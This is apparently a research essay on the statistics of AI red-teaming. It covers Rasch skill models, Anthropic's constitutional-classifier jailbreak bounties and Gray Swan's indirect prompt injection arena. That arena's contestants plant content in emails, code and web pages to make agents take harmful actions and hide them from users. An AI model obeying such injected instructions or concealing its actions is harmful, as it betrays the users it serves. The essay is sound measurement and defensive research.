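Suppose a novice has a skill of 0 and an expert a skill of 2. Each attempts the same task against a model with a difficulty of 0, and then against a hardened version with a difficulty of 2.

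| | Original model | Hardened model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novice | 50% | 12% |
| Expert | 88% | 50% |

If the developer hires the novice to test the original model and the expert to test the hardened one, the success rate is 50% both times, so the results show no improvement even though the model is much safer. If the developer keeps the original model and replaces the novice with the expert, the success rate rises from 50% to 88%, and the model seems to have become less safe. In this example, changing the tester shifts the success rate by the same amount as changing the model.

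A gap of two units is large. *CWE-bench* (2026) used a Rasch model to compare AI agents on 250 cybersecurity tasks and found a gap of about 1.5 units between the top tier of agents and the lower tier. On the task of median difficulty, the top tier had an estimated 77% chance of success and the lower tier had 42%.

The same gap in skill can produce very different gaps in percentage points. Two extra units of skill on the Rasch scale raise a tester's success rate by 38 points if it starts at 50%, but by only 10 points if it starts at 88%. When the invented testers from the first section switched from model X to model Y, tester C's success rate fell from 80% to 40% and tester B's fell from 30% to 10%. C's drop was twice as large as B's in percentage points, but the two are much closer on the Rasch scale, at 1.8 and 1.4 units. Some of the apparent differences in how testers respond to a change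 of model may therefore come from measuring in percentage points. Tester A, who succeeded 10% of the time against both models, still doesn't fit the pattern.

### Estimating skill and difficulty

Researchers can't observe skill or difficulty directly, so they look for the values that make the recorded successes and failures most likely. For example, in *MathDuels*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) had 19 AI models write math problems for one another, then estimated every model's ability and every problem's difficulty together from about 10,000 attempts.

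Adding the same number to every skill and every difficulty changes none of the predicted success rates, so the results determine only the differences between these values. Xu and colleagues therefore fixed one model's rating and measured everything else relative to it. In red teaming, an unchanging tester or reference model could provide the fixed point.

Skill and difficulty are also hard to estimate when everyone or no one solves a task. No one solved HackAPrompt's tenth challenge, so the results set a lower limit on its difficulty but no upper limit. Likewise, the 72 perfect scores in the HackerOne and Hack The Box contest set no upper limit on skill. In *MathDuels*, 39% of the problems were solved by every model other than the one that wrote them, so those problems did not help distinguish the models. Xu and colleagues added a mild penalty for extreme difficulty estimates, which keeps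 the estimates finite but can't supply the missing information.

If every tester attempts every task equally often, the Rasch model ranks the testers in the same order as their plain success rates, as happened in *CWE-bench*. The model is more useful when testers face different tasks, because it can adjust for how hard each tester's tasks were. Elo ratings do the same for chess players who face different opponents. Xu and colleagues point out that the Rasch model is mathematically the same as the Bradley–Terry model, which underlies Elo ratings. An attempt is like a match between a tester and a target, and two units on the Rasch scale equal about 347 Elo points.

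Elo ratings usually change after each match, depending on how far the result differed from the prediction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *am-ELO* that this makes the final ratings depend on the order of the matches, and they recommend estimating all the ratings at once. They study arenas where people compare the answers of two AI models, and they also estimate how reliably each person judges. Estimating judges' reliability could also help in red teaming when the judges differ as well as the testers.

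### Where red teaming breaks the assumptions

The Rasch model assumes that skill is one-dimensional, so a tester who is better than another against one target is better against every target. The HackerOne and Hack The Box results come surprisingly close to this. Of the 74 entrants who solved the final task, 72 had also solved the other ten. But the tasks were fairly similar, and persistent entrants would tend to solve more tasks. The assumption is much less plausible for an exercise that covers weapons, hate speech and malicious code. A chemist might do best on one of these topics and worst on another, and a single skill score would hide that difference.

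A common extension lets skill matter more for some tasks than for others. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024), which studies questions written to fool AI models, multiplies the gap between skill and difficulty by a number specific to each question. If that number is 2, the expert's two-unit advantage gives a 98% chance of success instead of 88%. If it is 0.5, the chance is 73%. In this model, the better tester is still better at everything. To represent the chemist as stronger on one topic and weaker on another, researchers would need a separate skill score for each kind of attack.

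In the model, skill and difficulty also stay fixed, but contestants learn, often from each other. During HackAPrompt, one team's new technique led to a big rise in leaderboard scores. In Tensor Trust, an online game in which players attack one another's defenses, each player could see every attack on their own account and whether it had worked. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) examines how players then changed their defenses or used the attacks against others. Someone who copies a successful attack may suddenly look much more skilled. Estimating all the ratings at once, as Liu and colleagues recommend, would average that person's results from before and after copying the attack. Updating the ratings after each attempt could capture the change, but would make them noisier.

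Difficulty can change too, even in a contest with fixed challenges. When Schulhoff and colleagues later re-sent successful prompts to the models they had beaten, many no longer worked on ChatGPT, largely because OpenAI had updated it. FlanT5-XXL hadn't changed, but the prompts' success rate on it still fell almost 10% short of the expected 100%. All the failures were on a challenge that generated a new random key for each run.

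The model treats attempts as independent after accounting for skill and difficulty, but testers build on what they have already tried. A person may fail forty times, find something that works, and then succeed on every later attempt. Counting each tester's result on a task as a single success or failure avoids this problem, but then the skill score also reflects how long the person was willing to keep trying.

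Finally, a chain of shared testers or targets must connect all the results, though not every tester has to attack every target. If only the novice attacks the original model, only the expert attacks the hardened one, and both succeed 50% of the time, the results can't show whether skill and difficulty both rose or neither did. If the novice also attacks the hardened model and succeeds 12% of the time, the results show that it is two units harder. Tensor Trust usually offered players about ten targets with balances similar to their own, so beginners and experts may rarely have attacked the same accounts, but players in between could connect them. Separate exercises at two companies often have no such connection.

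### Uses on red-team data

No published study seems to have fitted a Rasch model to attacks by human red teamers. The closest published work uses AI attackers. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. Each attacker tried to get answers to 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 tries per request. The success rate was the share of requests the target answered under whichever of four attack methods worked best for that pair.

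Panfilov and colleagues didn't estimate skill and difficulty from the attacks. They used each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning test, as a substitute for both. They converted the scores to log-odds, meaning the natural logarithm of the share of correct answers divided by the share of wrong ones, and defined the capability gap as the attacker's value minus the target's. They fitted a line for each target, and the median line was:

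log-odds of success = 1.73 × capability gap − 0.79

By this formula, an attacker with the same test score as its target would succeed on 31% of requests. An attacker that scored 80% would succeed on 71% of requests against a target that scored 60%. With the scores reversed, the success rate would be 8%.

This approach can predict results for pairings that nobody has tested. The curve for one family of open models closely matched the results for leading closed models of the time, which the researchers hadn't used to fit it. But a general test can't measure everything that makes a model hard to attack. Four early Llama models were much more resistant than their scores implied, probably because of their safety training. Stronger attack methods also shifted the curve and made it steeper, so an attacker's effective skill depends on its method as well as its test score.

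Panfilov and colleagues also used the formula to forecast that human red teamers will become less effective as models improve. This forecast is much more speculative because it represents a human tester by a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%, and nobody has shown that such scores predict how well people attack models. The researchers also note that people learn from each discovery and apply it elsewhere, which their AI attackers did not do.

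Several existing datasets could support a proper test with human attackers. The SaTML data identifies the attacking team and the defense in every conversation. *Tensor Trust* (2023) released numeric identifiers for attackers and defenders and the time of each attack, so a researcher could also estimate how players' skill changed. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 users in a randomized experiment with a game in which players try to extract a secret from a model. Randomization reduces the problem of people choosing their own targets. But users averaged only 18 prompts each, so the data would probably give much better estimates of the defenses' difficulty than of any one player's skill.

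## Anthropic's jailbreak bounties, where the best attacker decides the result

The organizers of a prompt-hacking contest can learn something from every solved task. A bounty for universal jailbreaks is closer to a yes-or-no test, because a single success shows that a defense can fail.

Anthropic has used such bounties since 2024 to test constitutional classifiers, which are filters that screen users' messages to a model and the model's replies. The company trains the filters on synthetic examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. It worries most about universal jailbreaks because it expects that someone building a weapon would need detailed answers to dozens of questions, so an attack that works on only one would help little.

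### The first bounty

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first bounty, which Anthropic ran through HackerOne for two months. The company invited 405 people from 800 applications, choosing them mostly by having a language model grade their answers to questions about skill, effort and ethics. The researchers estimate that 183 of them were active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked by the filters at least three times.

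The testers received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tried to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer all of them. Anthropic paid up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the tester got answered. A language model graded each answer by counting how many key details it shared with answers from a version of Claude without safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half of that version's average. Testers learned which answers had passed, and for most of the program they could resubmit each report once.

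The testers submitted 113 reports, and the researchers excluded 28, mostly as invalid or off-topic. None of the remaining 85 passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report passed on more than five questions, and no tester passed on more than six even with all their reports combined.

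The choice of questions affected the result. At the half-detail standard, more than 30 reports passed for the easiest question and only four for the hardest. With ten questions as easy as the easiest one, someone might have passed them all.

The result also depended on two judgments by the researchers. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the tester had benefited from a software error that let through up to 128 tokens (word fragments) after the filter flagged a reply. Sharma and colleagues didn't count it because the filter itself had worked. This makes sense in a study of filters, although a real attacker could have exploited the same error. They also concluded that the highest-scoring reports had mostly exploited the grading system, with answers that earned points but lacked the practical detail an attacker would need, so the nine near-successes are probably less alarming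 than they look.

Anthropic could not have sold access to a model with these filters, because they blocked about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai.

### Estimating the hours

Anthropic's headline figure for the bounty, "over 3,000" hours of red teaming, is the low end of an estimate with a mean of 4,720 hours and a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody timed the testers, so Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours from usage logs and a survey.

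They divided time into equal buckets and counted a tester as working during any bucket in which that person sent at least one query. The estimated working time is the number of those buckets multiplied by their length, so it depends on the length chosen. Suppose a tester sends one query every half hour for four hours. The estimate would be 40 minutes with five-minute buckets and the full four hours with half-hour buckets.

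To choose the length, the researchers surveyed 69 testers about how long they had spent and picked the value that best matched the answers. Each respondent received $50, regardless of the hours they reported. The researchers then measured the uncertainty with a bootstrap, drawing a new sample from the 69 responses 100,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculating the total each time. If the total varies a lot between samples, it depends heavily on who happened to answer the survey.

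Sharma and colleagues also checked whether the resulting intervals were wide enough. They repeatedly estimated the bucket length from 45 respondents and used that estimate to predict the total hours reported by the other 24. The interval contained the reported total 90% of the time only when it ran from about the 0.05th to the 99.95th percentile of the bootstrap results, so an ordinary bootstrap interval would have been much too narrow.

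The wider interval still doesn't correct for people overstating their hours, which the researchers acknowledge as a possible bias. It also assumes that the testers who answered the survey worked much like those who didn't.

Even an exact total wouldn't show who spent the hours. It would count a newcomer's hour the same as a full-time bug-bounty hunter's, and the pool included both. If the 183 active testers did nearly all the work and divided it equally, each spent about 26 hours. If the work was instead as concentrated as in Anthropic's 2022 crowdworker exercise, about 28 people spent 135 hours each and the other 155 spent six hours each. With the same headcount and total hours, the second pool would be much more likely to find an attack that takes 50 hours of persistent work.

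Pay influences who puts in those hours. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, or about $20 per estimated hour, the rate it had paid its Upwork freelancers in 2022. The best testers could expect to earn more than that, but someone with a well-paid security job might still have had better uses for the time.

### The public demonstration

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to jailbreak a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had filters against chemical-weapons questions. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions, one per level. Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and decided that the other two did not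 qualify. The participant with the universal jailbreak was a team of two.

The headline figure of 339 participants counts only users who had passed at least one question, according to a footnote. Anthropic counted 13,960 users in all, who together spent more than 10,000 hours. The four who cleared every level were 1.2% of the 339 but 0.03% of everyone who tried.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that each successful participant needed at least 33 hours, with a mean of 50. In a seven-day event, 33 hours is nearly five hours a day, so the result depended partly on who had that much free time. A five-day event would have ended with no successes, and a longer one might have had more than four.

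The bounty and the demonstration took similar amounts of effort, at least counting only the 339, but they differed in many other ways.

| | Bounty | Public demonstration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 405 invited, 183 active | 13,960 users, of whom 339 passed at least one question |
| Duration | Two months | Seven days |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 for the 339, over 10,000 for everyone |
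| Questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Score needed, relative to the unprotected model's average | 50% | 42% to 91%, depending on the question |
| Feedback | After each report, usually with one resubmission | From an automated grader, over many rounds |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Passed on every question | 0 | 4 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

Several of these differences helped the demonstration's attackers. They had fewer questions to answer, all on one kind of weapon, so a single strategy was more likely to work on all of them. They could also check their progress far more often. On the sixth question, successful participants needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader. The filters were probably also more permissive. Anthropic doesn't give a refusal rate for them, but the improved chemical-weapons filters that Sharma and colleagues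 describe in the same paper raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. But the passing score was stricter than the bounty's for seven of the eight questions.

The participants differed too. Anthropic had screened the bounty testers for skill, while the demonstration attracted a much larger, self-selected group. Since the system, the rules and the people all changed at once, the results can't show which change mattered most.

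Later summaries can confuse the bug bounty with the demonstration. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's post about the 2026 system, refers to a bug bounty in which participants found one universal jailbreak. Participants in the 2025 paper's bounty found none, so Anthropic probably means the demonstration.

### How two people can decide the result

The four participants who cleared all eight levels of the demonstration spent about 200 hours on it, or 5% of the 3,700 hours spent by all participants. If those four had not taken part and nobody else had succeeded, Anthropic could have reported that 335 people spent 3,500 hours without clearing all eight levels. The test would have seemed almost as thorough, but the result would have been the opposite.

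Such results can be sensitive to who takes part. Suppose a pool the size of the first bounty's includes two people who each have a 50% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in 50 hours, and nobody else has any chance. The pool fails only if both of them fail, which happens 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5).

| Experts taking part | Testers | Total hours | Chance that somebody succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
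| Both | 183 | 4,720 | 75% |
| One | 182 | 4,670 | 50% |
| Neither | 181 | 4,620 | 0% |

Losing both experts reduces the headcount by 1% and the hours by 2%, but it reduces the chance of success from 75% to zero. Hiring another thousand people like the remaining 181 would leave it at zero, because the chance that somebody succeeds is one minus the product of everyone's chances of failing, and a tester who is certain to fail doesn't change that product.

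This calculation assumes that the two experts succeed or fail independently. If they know the same methods, they will tend to fail on the same systems, and the chance that at least one succeeds will be closer to 50% than to 75%. A second expert with different methods therefore raises that chance more than one who works like the first.

Results can differ by luck even when the pool of testers stays the same. If two laboratories tested identical systems, each with both experts taking part, there would be a 37.5% chance that one would report a universal jailbreak and the other would report none. A reader who saw only those two reports would naturally conclude that the system with no reported jailbreak was safer.

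Organizers can't know in advance who these experts are, but they can give them more reason to take part. By May 2025, Anthropic was offering up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, which it calculated as $520 an hour for a skilled tester who needed 50 hours. For someone with a 50% chance of success, the expected pay would be half that.

### The 2026 system

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested four generations of filter against human red teamers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). The first had the same design as the 2025 filters, with separate checks on messages and replies. The second checked each reply together with the message that prompted it. The third used less computation and had two stages, with a small filter passing suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The last, which the researchers call "production-grade", used signals from inside the model for its first stage.

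Testers had eight target questions, again on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and an answer again passed if it scored at least half as much as the unprotected model's. The main measure was now the number of "high-risk vulnerabilities" per query, rather than whether anyone found a universal jailbreak. A high-risk vulnerability was an attack that passed on at least six of the eight questions.

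| Filter | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Passed on all eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
| Checks replies in context | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | Not given |
| Production-grade | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |

The production-grade filter had the lowest rate, after an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, but that rate is based on a single finding. If the filter were no harder to break per query than the 2025 design, chance alone would still split the 14 findings at least this much in its favor about 15% of the time. That calculation also assumes that queries are independent, but a few people may have made most of the queries and most of the discoveries.

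Cunningham and colleagues also note that the one successful attack took 30 hours to develop, longer than the fastest successful attack on any of the other three filters. This is weak evidence that the filter is harder to break, because the fastest of 13 successful attacks will usually take less time than a single one, even if the two filters are equally hard to break.

The first row of the table shows how much results can change for one basic design. Nobody passed on all ten questions in the original bounty, but testers found four attacks that passed on all eight in the rebuilt version, taking an average of 27 hours by their own estimates. The rebuilt filters were far more permissive, blocking 0.07% of ordinary traffic instead of 44%, and there were fewer questions. The testers may also have improved. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company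 started its next bounty in 2025 with researchers from the first one, who had practiced against this kind of defense.

The two-stage filter provides the clearest evidence that the choice of testers mattered. In the bounty, no single attack got the system to answer all eight questions in as much detail as the unprotected model did. But expert red teamers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

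### Findings per query and per hour

Dividing by queries or hours is an attempt to make exercises of different sizes comparable. It works poorly between the 2025 and 2026 systems.

The first bounty can't be compared per query because Sharma and colleagues don't report the total number of queries. The public demonstration has chat totals for two groups, and its four complete successes come to about 0.013 per 1,000 chats among the 339 participants who passed at least one question, and about 0.005 per 1,000 among all users. Including the casual users makes the system look more than twice as hard to break. The lower rate matches the rate for the best 2026 system, but the demonstration's rate counts only attacks that passed on every question, and a chat may not be the same unit as a query.

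To leave out people who had joined the bounty to use the model for something else, Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from users whom the filters had refused more than 5% of the time. This is sensible, but whether a user passes that cutoff depends on the system as well as the user. Suppose someone sends the same 1,000 queries to two systems, and a strict filter refuses 60 while a looser one refuses 40. The first system's total would include all 1,000 queries, and the second's would include none. A tester who was very good at avoiding refusals could also fall below the cutoff and not be counted.

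The effort behind each query also varies. One tester may think for an hour before sending a message, while another may use a program that sends hundreds. If a pool of testers automates more and sends more queries but finds the same number of attacks, it finds fewer attacks per query, and the defense looks better.

Counting hours avoids some of these problems and allows a rough comparison. In the first bounty, nine reports passed on at least seven of the ten questions, or about 1.9 per 1,000 hours. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in the production-grade system in 1,736 hours, or about 0.6 per 1,000 hours. At face value, serious weaknesses took more than three times as long to find in the newer system, which also blocked far less ordinary traffic. But one tester could have filed several of the nine reports, the questions and models were different, and the definition of a serious weakness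 had changed. The hours were also measured slightly differently. Cunningham and colleagues fixed the bucket length at five minutes for the 2026 estimate, whereas Sharma and colleagues had fitted it to their survey.

The incentives changed even within the 2026 study. Before testing the last two filters, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, let participants practice on the old ones and let them query without drawing on a limited credit. It also raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that worked on fewer questions. The new rewards encourage testers to look for universal jailbreaks but give them less reason to report an attack that works on six questions. Such attacks still count as high-risk vulnerabilities, so if testers report fewer of them, the new rewards could be part of the reason.

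If many of the same people took part in the later bounties, their experience would have made the newer filters' results more impressive. Cunningham and colleagues don't say how many participants there were or how many were returning, so readers can't judge how large this effect was.

### Later bounties and the launch of Fable 5

No laboratory seems to have published success counts per participant for a jailbreak bounty held in late 2025 or 2026. Sharma and colleagues came closest, charting each tester's best result in the earlier bounty. The 2026 paper reports findings for each filter, but not whether the 13 vulnerabilities in the 2025 design came from 13 people or from two. Gray Swan's public arenas, by contrast, report average success rates over very large numbers of attacks.

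Anthropic gives even less detail about its later testing. It says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organizations and its own teams spent thousands of hours attacking Claude Fable 5's safeguards before the model launched in June 2026, and that nobody found a universal jailbreak. It doesn't break the hours down by group or skill.

Within days of the launch, researchers at Amazon got the model to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from looking for. On June 12, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users until July 1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as minor because less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. The Amazon result doesn't contradict the earlier testing, which concerned universal jailbreaks,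 but it shows that one group's success can have large consequences.

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that an independent hacker also claimed a jailbreak shortly after the launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real one. A similar question of scope came up with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. *Claude 4 You*, a commentary on that model's release, notes that FAR.AI found a universal jailbreak in a six-hour test. It worked on questions about chemical weapons, while Anthropic's strongest filters covered only biological weapons.

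Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates an attack on how much it lets the user do, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily other people could obtain it. An attack that only a specialist could find would therefore get a lower rating than the same attack posted on a public forum. To judge how easily others could obtain an attack, the companies will need to know how the people who found it compare with everyone else who might look for it.

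## Gray Swan's public arenas, 2025 and 2026

One or two people can decide the outcome of a bounty because it takes only one success. A success rate averaged over hundreds of thousands of attempts should depend much less on individuals. Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh security company, has published many such averages since September 2024, when it opened its Arena website. Anyone can compete there for prizes by attacking AI models. By December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed 19 challenges, 147 tested models and 8.5 million conversations.

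### The indirect prompt injection arena

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest to hijack AI agents. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, mostly leading ones from late 2025, and succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%). Gray Swan designed the contest with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies, and offered $40,000 in prizes.

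Each of the 41 scenarios began with an agent partway through an ordinary job for a user. The contestant controlled one piece of material the agent was about to read, such as an email, a code file or a web page. In 18 scenarios the agent used tools for tasks such as shopping or home automation, in 15 it worked on software, and in eight it operated a graphical interface. Contestants could see the conversation so far and knew which harmful action they had to trigger, which is more than a real attacker would usually know. The researchers treated four scenarios as a pilot and left them out of the results for individual models.

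Most attacks had to pass two tests. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model checked whether the agent's final reply kept the user from noticing. The researchers asked companies to switch off any separate filters, so the results describe the models without that protection.

An attempt was a single try against one model in one scenario. Contestants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attempt for judging, and they submitted 67,634 attempts. The published success rates divide successes by all attempts, so a working attack that the contestant never submitted counts as a failure. Dividing by submissions instead would give an overall rate of 12.8%.

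Contestants had the highest success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5% of about 19,600 attempts, and the lowest against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5% of about 12,000. That is roughly 1,670 successes against Gemini and 60 against Opus. They succeeded at least once against Gemini in all 37 main scenarios and against Opus in 13. Among the other models, the rate was 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.8% for Kimi K2.

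The models didn't all face the same test. Three couldn't process images, so they skipped the scenarios with graphical interfaces, where Gemini did worst, with a rate of 16.2%. GPT-5.1 joined only for the second half of the main contest. Gemini, Kimi K2 and Haiku reasoned at length before answering, but the researchers had turned off extended reasoning for the other ten.

### How much came from a few people

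The top 50 contestants accounted for about 88% each of the attempts, submissions and successes. They averaged about 4,800 attempts and 150 successes each, compared with 79 attempts and 2.5 successes for the other 414. Attempts were even more concentrated than in Anthropic's 2022 exercise, where about 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks.

Dziemian and colleagues write that this pattern suggests "a small number of skilled participants disproportionately influence the results". The published percentages support "small number" better than "skilled", because they don't show whether these participants succeeded at a higher rate than others. If the same 50 people made 88% of the attempts and had 88% of the successes, they succeeded 3.2% of the time, like everyone else, and had more successes only because they made more attempts. But if the researchers ranked contestants separately on each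 measure, the 50 with the most successes may not be the 50 with the most attempts, and could have a much higher success rate.

In both cases, the attempts contain much less information than the same number of independent attempts would. If attempts were spread evenly within the top 50 and evenly among the other contestants, the 464 contestants are equivalent to about 64 who each made the same number of attempts. The effective sample size also depends on the intraclass correlation, which the paper doesn't report. A value of 0.01 would mean that contestants' true success rates had a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points around the 3.2% average. The 271,588 attempts would then contain as much information as about 6,300 independent ones, and the margin of error on the overall rate would be 0.4 percentage points instead of 0.07.

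The paper's own margins of error are closer to the smaller figure. It reports a 95% confidence interval of 4.68% to 4.96% for the tool-use scenarios, about as wide as 90,000 independent attempts would produce. That interval would be reasonable if the same people attacked again in the same proportions, but a new group of contestants could easily produce a rate outside it.

Individuals also mattered a great deal in the paper's search for "universal" attacks, a looser term here than in Anthropic's bounties. The researchers grouped successful attacks with very similar wording and kept the groups that worked in at least three scenarios. Five groups qualified, and in each of the first four, one person had written every attack.

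| Group | Successful attacks | Scenarios | Models | Contributors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 63 | 21 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 11 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 18 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 19 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

One of the paper's headline findings, that universal attacks work in 21 of the 41 scenarios, therefore comes from a single contestant. If that person had not taken part and nobody else had found the same attack, the figure would have been eight. However, the grouping method makes it more likely that all the attacks in a group come from one person, because people reuse their own wording, while two contestants with the same idea would often phrase it too differently to be grouped together.

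Finding an effective attack can also raise the overall success rate against a model. Dziemian and colleagues link sudden increases in successes against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 to the discovery of attacks that worked widely. They sorted all attempts into 27 strategies, with success rates from 1.6% to 4.3%, and warn that some contestants may have used one strategy repeatedly. A strategy's success rate may therefore partly reflect the skill of the contestants who used it most.

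### The case that the ranking reflects the models

Dziemian and colleagues nevertheless argue that the differences in success rates reflect the models more than the contestants. Contestants didn't know which model they were attacking. The site gave each person a different set of invented names and listed the models alphabetically by those names, so the default model was effectively random. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and the number of attackers had no clear link to the success rate. The models' ranking by success rate also stayed largely the same as the contest went on.

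These precautions and checks are sensible, but each leaves a gap. Invented names stopped contestants from choosing a model by its reputation, but they could still switch models whenever they liked and notice which ones gave in easily.

Groups of attackers with similar headcounts may still have differed in skill or number of attempts. This makes the lack of a link between headcount and success weak evidence. Most of the headcounts were also so similar that a link would have been hard to detect.

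The stable order is better evidence, since luck or a brief burst of effort is unlikely to explain it. But if the strongest contestants favored certain models throughout the contest, the order would be stable and still partly reflect which contestants attacked which models.

### Equal headcounts with unequal effort

Suppose two models are equally hard to attack. Experts succeed in 10% of their attempts against either model, and novices in 1%. Each model receives 1,000 attempts from 10 experts and 140 novices. The only difference is that the experts make 100 of the attempts on the first model and 500 on the second.

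| | Expert attempts | Expert successes | Novice attempts | Novice successes | Pooled rate | Rate with equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First model | 100 | 10 | 900 | 9 | 1.9% | 5.5% |
| Second model | 500 | 50 | 500 | 5 | 5.5% | 5.5% |

The pooled rate (all successes divided by all attempts) makes the second model look almost three times as vulnerable. Running the contest ten times as long with the same mix of attempts would give the same two rates, so the ranking would look stable.

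The last column corrects for this by calculating each model's expert and novice rates separately, then averaging them with the same weights for both models, here half and half. Giving experts 30% of the weight, their share of all 2,000 attempts, would make both models' rates 3.7%. Epidemiologists use the same method, called direct standardization, to compare death rates in towns whose residents differ in age.

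Weighting helps only if the groups are sensible. If the organizers define experts as people who succeeded often in this contest, someone may count as an expert just because they mostly attacked an easy model. Contestants' records from earlier contests would be a better way to identify experts. Weighting also can't correct for differences within a group, such as the best experts all preferring one model.

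Weighting can also make results less precise. The first model's expert rate comes from only 100 attempts but gets half the weight. If attempts are independent, the standard error rises from about 0.4 percentage points for the pooled rate to 1.5 points for the weighted rate.

The weights can decide which model looks safer. Suppose the experts' success rate against the second model were 6% and the novices' were 2%, with the first model unchanged. If experts have a tenth of the weight, the first model looks safer, with an overall rate of 1.9% against the second's 2.4%. If they have half the weight, the second looks safer, at 4.0% against the first's 5.5%. The right weights depend on whether the reader worries more about skilled attackers or casual ones.

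Another option is to average the contestants' individual success rates, so that everyone counts equally. In the arena, this would give 89% of the weight to the 414 people who made about 12% of the attempts. It would mainly measure how well casual attackers do, and it would be noisy because many of them made few attempts.

A better comparison of two models would use only the people who attacked both, because each person's general skill then largely cancels out. Judging by the headcounts, the average contestant attacked only about four of the 13 models, but the busiest contestants probably attacked many more. Gray Swan gave the full data to the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, so they could make this comparison. The AI companies received only the attacks on their own models and on open models. Assigning testers to models in advance would avoid much of the problem.

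Even so, differences in who attacked each model can't plausibly explain the arena's largest gaps. A pooled rate lies between the rates of its weakest and strongest groups, so in the example above, two equally robust models could differ by a factor of ten at most. Gemini's rate was about 17 times Opus's. If the two models were equally robust, the strongest contestants would have to be at least 17 times as successful as the weakest, and the two models would need almost completely different attackers. So Opus is almost certainly harder to attack than Gemini, at least in these scenarios.

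But with the skill gap in the example, moving about 3% of the attempts from novices to experts would be enough to explain a difference as small as the one between Sonnet's 1.0% and Haiku's 1.3%.

The bias could also run in the other direction. Opus received about 12,000 attempts, compared with an average of about 21,000 per model. If weaker contestants gave up on Opus before the experts did, a larger share of its attempts came from experts, and the published rates would understate its advantage over the other models.

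### Resending the successful attacks

Dziemian and colleagues also selected 2,679 successful attacks, up to nine for each combination of model and scenario, and sent them unchanged to all 13 models in the contest and to two that had not been in it. Models that couldn't process images received 2,449. Since nobody could choose which model to attack this time, differences in effort during this test can't explain the results.

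Opus was again the hardest model to attack, with an attack success rate of 2.5%, and the Claude models were the most robust family. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the weakest model in the contest by a wide margin, but its attack success rate was now 45%, below Nova 1 Premier's 51% and Qwen3 VL's 53%. It may therefore have come last in the contest partly because of who attacked it and which scenarios they chose.

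However, the selection of attacks still depends on the contest. Contestants had written 344 of the 2,679 attacks against Gemini but only 44 against Opus, because so few attacks on Opus had worked. Opus's 2.5% means that about 67 attacks succeeded. At least half of the 44 written against Opus worked on it again, so they made up about a third or more of the successes, despite being less than 2% of the set. If contestants had beaten Opus more often, the set would contain more attacks written against it, and its score would probably be worse.

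The two added models, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 with extended reasoning turned off, had an advantage because no contestant had written attacks against them. Gemini 3 Pro's 16% therefore isn't strictly comparable with Gemini 2.5 Pro's 45%. Despite this advantage, Kimi K2 without extended reasoning did worse (35%) than the contest version with it (30%), so the true benefit of reasoning may be larger than five points.

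Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, and many failed. The attacks worked again at least 50% of the time on the Claude and GPT models, about the same rate as on less robust models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, Nova 1 Premier and Qwen3 VL.

A rerun rate near 50% can come from a mix of attacks that always work and attacks that rarely do, even if no attack works half the time. Suppose contestants try 100 attacks that always work and 1,000 that work one time in ten. The contest will record about 100 successes from each group. When the organizers resend those 200 successful attacks, all the reliable ones will succeed again but only about 10 of the others will, for a rerun rate of 55%.

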